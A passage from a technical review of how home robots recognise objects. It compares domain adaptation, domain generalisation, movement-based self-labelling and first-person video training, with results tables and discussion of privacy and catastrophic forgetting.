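Kishida and colleagues then tried *unsupervised domain adaptation*, which trains a network on labelled images of one kind (here, handheld objects) and unlabelled images of another (here, the rooms). The network learns to name the objects in the labelled images while also giving the two kinds of image similar internal descriptions. In one common version, a second network learns to tell from a description which kind of image it came from, and the first network learns to produce descriptions that make this impossible. Ideally, a mug in a hand and a mug on a shelf end up with similar descriptions that still differ from those of bowls.

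This reduces the divergence between the two kinds of image in Ben-David and colleagues' bound, but it doesn't guarantee that the network matches objects of the same kind. A network could give mugs on shelves the same description as handheld bowls, and the two collections would look as similar overall as if it had matched mugs with mugs.

| Training method | Known objects named correctly | The same, when rejecting at least 90% of unknowns |
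|---|---|---|
| Handheld images only | 15.6% | 4.0% |
| Best ordinary domain adaptation | 37.4% | 13.4% |
| Domain adaptation designed for unknown objects | 35.5% | 15.9% |
| The same, learning 16 objects at a time with stored images | 32.4% | 17.3% |

Adaptation more than doubled accuracy without using any labels from the rooms, so the mismatch between handheld and room images caused some of the errors. The results don't show how much of the remaining loss the mismatch explains, because the team didn't train a network on labelled room images for comparison.

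Unknown objects cause trouble during adaptation because the unlabelled images are full of them. The team's object detector drew boxes around 96.7% of the objects in the rooms, but only 1.5% of its boxes contained an object. If that proportion also held for the 205,392 crops used in adaptation, only about 3,000 of them showed objects, and the rest showed things like table edges and patches of wall. Adaptation makes the descriptions of all these crops resemble those of handheld objects, so the description of a table edge becomes more like that of a mug or a sock.

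Unknown objects cause trouble again when the robot uses the classifier. The usual way to reject them is to ignore answers below a confidence threshold. But a classifier also gives low confidence to known objects in unfamiliar surroundings. In the last row of the table, a threshold strict enough to reject 90% of unknown objects also discarded almost half of the correct answers. The classifier rejected scissors, a known class, 90% of the time and never named them correctly, while it named 45% of glass bottles correctly.

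The 17.3% also reflects the difficulty of telling similar objects apart. When the classifier didn't have to reject unknowns, the right object was among its ten highest-scoring answers 72% of the time. Each category has ten objects, so the classifier may often have recognised an object as a cup but confused it with another cup. If so, a robot that only has to fetch any cup would do better than these scores suggest.

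Light made little difference, with accuracy at 17.9% by day and 16.0% at night. Networks with higher ImageNet scores tended to do better, but several of them, including ResNet-50, did worse than ResNet-18. All of these networks are old, as are those in the ARID experiment.

### Adding categories without images from the home

A manufacturer may have no pictures of a customer's home with which to adapt a classifier. *Domain generalisation* methods therefore use only the original training images to try to make the classifier less sensitive to changes in general. *On the Challenges of Open World Recognition under Shifting Visual Domains* combined three of these methods with three ways of learning new categories over time. The networks started with 11 of the 51 categories that the turntable set shares with ARID and learned 15 more, five at a time. The other 25 stayed unknown.

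After training on turntable images, the networks named known objects correctly about 65% of the time on turntable images and about 20% of the time on ARID. When they could also answer "unknown", their accuracy on ARID fell to about 7%.

That second fall has the same cause as the one in the experimental home. Each network compares an image with the average description of every category and rejects the image if none is close enough. The threshold is based on images like those in training. ARID's images are further from every average, so the networks reject mugs as unknown even though mugs are one of their categories.

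One generalisation method changed the colour, contrast and cropping of training images, searching for the combinations that caused the most errors. Another trained the network to predict each picture's rotation, which requires attention to the object's shape. The third hid the features that had contributed most to a correct answer, so the network had to learn to use others.

The overall score was the harmonic mean of accuracy on known objects and accuracy on unknown ones, which is low if either is low. For example, a network that correctly names 7% of known objects and rejects 95% of unknown ones scores 13%. Generalisation methods more than tripled the score of one of the three learning methods on ARID and raised another's to 27.3%, but the scores stayed 30 to 40 points below those on turntable images.

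These networks didn't learn from web photographs, so the fall from 65% to 20% doesn't measure the gap between web and robot images. The threshold problem probably applies to web-trained classifiers too, since it arises whenever someone sets a threshold on one kind of image and uses it on another.

### Labelling a difficult view from an easy one

A robot can also do something a web photograph doesn't allow, which is to move and look at the same object from another side. Chaplot, Dalal and colleagues (2021), in *SEAL*, used this to retrain a detector without human labels. They started with a web-trained Mask R-CNN and proceeded as follows:

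1. The robot moves through a home and records colour pictures, distances and its own position.
2. Software divides the home into 5 cm cells. For each cell and category, it stores the highest score the detector has given from any viewpoint.
3. A cell gets the label "couch" if that category has the highest score and the score is above 0.9. If no category scores above 0.9, the cell gets no label.
4. Software joins neighbouring cells with the same label into one object and marks that object in every picture that shows it, including those in which the detector missed it.
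5. The detector trains on these pictures and labels.

They also trained the robot's movements by rewarding it for every cell that scored above 0.9 for some category. This encourages the robot to keep looking at an object from new positions until the detector is confident.

The experiments used computer scans of real homes, 25 for training and five for testing, and six object categories, including chairs, beds and televisions. Average precision, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 34.8 to 40.0 in homes the robot had never explored. After the robot also explored each test home for 300 steps, average precision reached 41.2. Another simulated robot that used the retrained detector to search for objects succeeded 62.7% of the time, compared with 54.4% before retraining.

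Chaplot and colleagues also replaced parts of the method to find out which ones mattered. The untouched detector scored 34.8, and the alternatives gave these scores in unexplored homes:

| Robot's movement | Detector trained on its own answers | Detector trained on labels from the map |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 33.4 | 35.4 |
| Trained to seek confident views | 35.4 | 40.0 |

Training on pictures from homes barely helped when the detector learned from its own answer to each picture. It improved when a confident answer from one viewpoint was used to correct a wrong or missing answer from another, and it improved much more when the robot had looked for views that gave confident answers. Viewpoint must therefore have caused some of the original errors, since the detector could recognise the same objects from a better position.

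In *Move to See Better*, Fang, Jain and colleagues (2020) compared labels of this kind with correct ones. Their simulated robot moved at random until the detector was confident about an object, then recorded 25 views of it. Software combined these views into a three-dimensional outline, which it used to label every picture. They retrained the detector on ten indoor scenes and tested it on four others.

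| Category | Before retraining | After training on the robot's labels | After training on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed | 15.2 | 5.6 | 27.2 |
| Chair | 21.5 | 36.2 | 53.6 |
| Couch | 23.5 | 18.9 | 48.7 |
| Table | 2.4 | 8.5 | 27.0 |
| Plant | 11.7 | 37.3 | 35.0 |
| Television | 43.7 | 57.9 | 58.3 |
| Average | 19.7 | 27.4 | 41.6 |

On average, training on the robot's labels gave 35% of the gain from training on correct ones. The robot's labels worked about as well as correct labels for plants and televisions, but they made the detector worse for beds and couches. Fang, Jain and colleagues traced the couch problem to the original detector, which often labelled couches as beds with high confidence. Their method then spread the wrong label to every view. Moving the robot corrects errors that depend on the viewpoint, but it can make other errors worse.

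Small errors in the robot's estimate of its own position also matter, because they misalign the views. When the simulation included realistic movement errors, the labels scored 23.2 instead of 26.2 and lost most of their advantage over the detector on its own, which scored 21.4.

Neither experiment tested the small objects that robots seem to have most trouble with. SEAL's method discards any object smaller than 0.025 m³ (200 of its cells), and an 8 cm mug occupies at most 27 cells. Engineers could lower that limit, but they would need more accurate distance and position estimates to avoid confusing the mug with the table under it.

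The gains may also differ in a real home. Gervet and colleagues found that scans distort some objects, so the detectors in these experiments may have partly learned to cope with bad scans.

In both cases, the detector stopped learning before its final test. *Interactron* (2022) describes a detector that keeps adapting in new surroundings. Training normally adjusts a network to reduce its *loss*, a number that measures how far its answers are from the correct labels. A robot in a new home has no correct labels, so this system learns in advance how to compute a useful loss without them.

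Moving can also help a robot without retraining. The 2026 system described in the previous section, for example, looks again when it is uncertain. This is simpler than retraining if the robot has time for a second look.

### Training on first-person video

Developers can also replace or supplement web photographs with video from cameras that people wear while doing chores. These videos show hands and objects at close range in real rooms, and nobody composes the individual frames. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation*, a survey by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes four ways to use them: converting the video into demonstrations in a robot's format, extracting signals such as hand movements, training a network to describe images, and training a network to predict what happens next.

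Most of this research is about controlling robots. Its success rates measure control as well as recognition, so they are indirect evidence of how first-person video affects recognition.

*EgoVLA* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a *vision-language-action model*, which takes pictures and a written instruction and outputs movements. The model began as a vision-language model and then learned to predict people's hand movements from about 500,000 examples in first-person video. Without any robot data, it failed every task on a simulated humanoid robot, including pouring, which the videos had shown. Yang and colleagues attribute this to differences in appearance, perception and movement between people and robots. The experiment can't separate the effects of these differences, so it doesn't show that the model failed to recognise anything.

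They then trained it on 100 robot demonstrations for each of 12 tasks. The table shows average success rates for short tasks, such as flipping a mug, and longer ones, such as sorting cans.

| Training after the vision-language model | Short tasks, familiar backgrounds | Short tasks, new backgrounds | Long tasks, familiar backgrounds | Long tasks, new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person video and robot demonstrations | 77.8% | 69.1% | 45.9% | 28.8% |
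| Robot demonstrations only | 64.6% | 51.3% | 26.7% | 11.2% |

First-person video helped in every column. The comparison between backgrounds is the most informative about vision, because only the room and table textures were new. On short tasks, new backgrounds lowered success by 8.7 points with first-person video and 13.3 without it, but on long tasks they lowered it by 17.1 points with the video and 15.5 without. So the video may have made the model less sensitive to its surroundings, but much of the benefit seems to come from learning how hands move.

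Robot demonstrations mattered more than first-person video. When Yang and colleagues used only half of the demonstrations, success on familiar backgrounds fell to 48.2% for short tasks and 7.4% for long ones, well below the scores without any first-person video.

More recently, in *AtomEgo*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested models on a real two-armed robot. They added about 1,080 hours of first-person recordings to about 1,560 hours of robot data. Their vision-language-action models follow the design of Physical Intelligence's π0.5. They also included a *world-action model*, which learns to predict future video frames along with the robot's movements. All models then trained on the same demonstrations of seven tasks. The "changed" tests altered one aspect of each task, such as an object's position or appearance.

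| Model and earlier training | Normal conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language-action, robot data only | 42.9% | 22.9% |
| With first-person video, using separate outputs for people and robots | 45.7% | 41.4% |
| With first-person video, then matched recordings, then robot data | 64.3% | 42.9% |
| World-action, robot data only | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| World-action, with first-person video | 21.4% | 20.0% |

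Adding first-person video nearly doubled the success of the vision-language-action models under changed conditions. This fits the idea that robot data cover too few objects and rooms. But the same video made the world-action model worse, so more varied pictures don't always help. Wu and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on how well the training connects people's movements to the robot's. Their best model also learned from about 20 hours of matched recordings of people and robots performing the same tasks, so its gain can't all be credited to ordinary first-person video. Wang and colleagues give a similar warning about studies that mix several sources of data.

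Each percentage comes from 70 trials, but these were ten repetitions of each of seven tasks, and repetitions of a task often had the same result. All 15 successes of the world-action model with first-person video under normal conditions came from two tasks. If a model goes from always failing one task to always succeeding at it, its average rises by 14 points. A difference of 20 points is therefore promising but could depend on only one or two tasks.

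### Labels, privacy and forgetting

A few human labels on images from the home seem to help most when a robot can apply them to other views. Chaplot and colleagues labelled ten frames in each test home. Fine-tuning the original detector on those frames alone raised its average precision from 34.8 to only 35.1. Combining them with the robot's map raised it to 42.6, compared with 41.2 for the map without human labels.

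When Fang, Jain and colleagues labelled one of the 25 views of each object, the quality of the labels on their training scenes rose from 26.2 to 44.6. This helps with objects that the detector can't recognise from any side, which would otherwise never get a correct label. The benefit was smaller for four new categories, including cushions and beanbags. A detector trained after the labels were spread to the other views scored 70.4, compared with 68.0 for one trained only on the views people had labelled.

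Labelling by outside workers is also a privacy risk, as the leaked Roomba pictures showed. A robot that labels its own pictures avoids that risk only if it can retrain itself without sending the pictures elsewhere. Showing objects to a robot against a plain background reveals little about a home, but the domain adaptation that followed in Kishida and colleagues' experiment used pictures from all over the rooms. With first-person video, the people who wear the cameras and anyone else they film lose some privacy instead.

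Retraining can also make a network lose what it learned earlier, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Kishida and colleagues measured this by training their classifier on the 160 objects in ten batches. With a method that kept no old images, it named 6.9% of the objects correctly at the end, compared with 34.4% when it learned all of them at once. Keeping 2,000 old images to reuse in later training, less than 4% of the handheld training set, raised accuracy to between 32% and 33%.

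Forgetting is therefore largely avoidable when the old images show objects against a plain background. It may be harder to avoid when a network learns from the rooms, because conditions there change too. In Pasquale and colleagues' experiments, the networks with every layer fine-tuned lost the most accuracy on the next day's images. Storing pictures from many days would give the network more varied training examples, but the robot would have to keep a growing record of the inside of someone's home.
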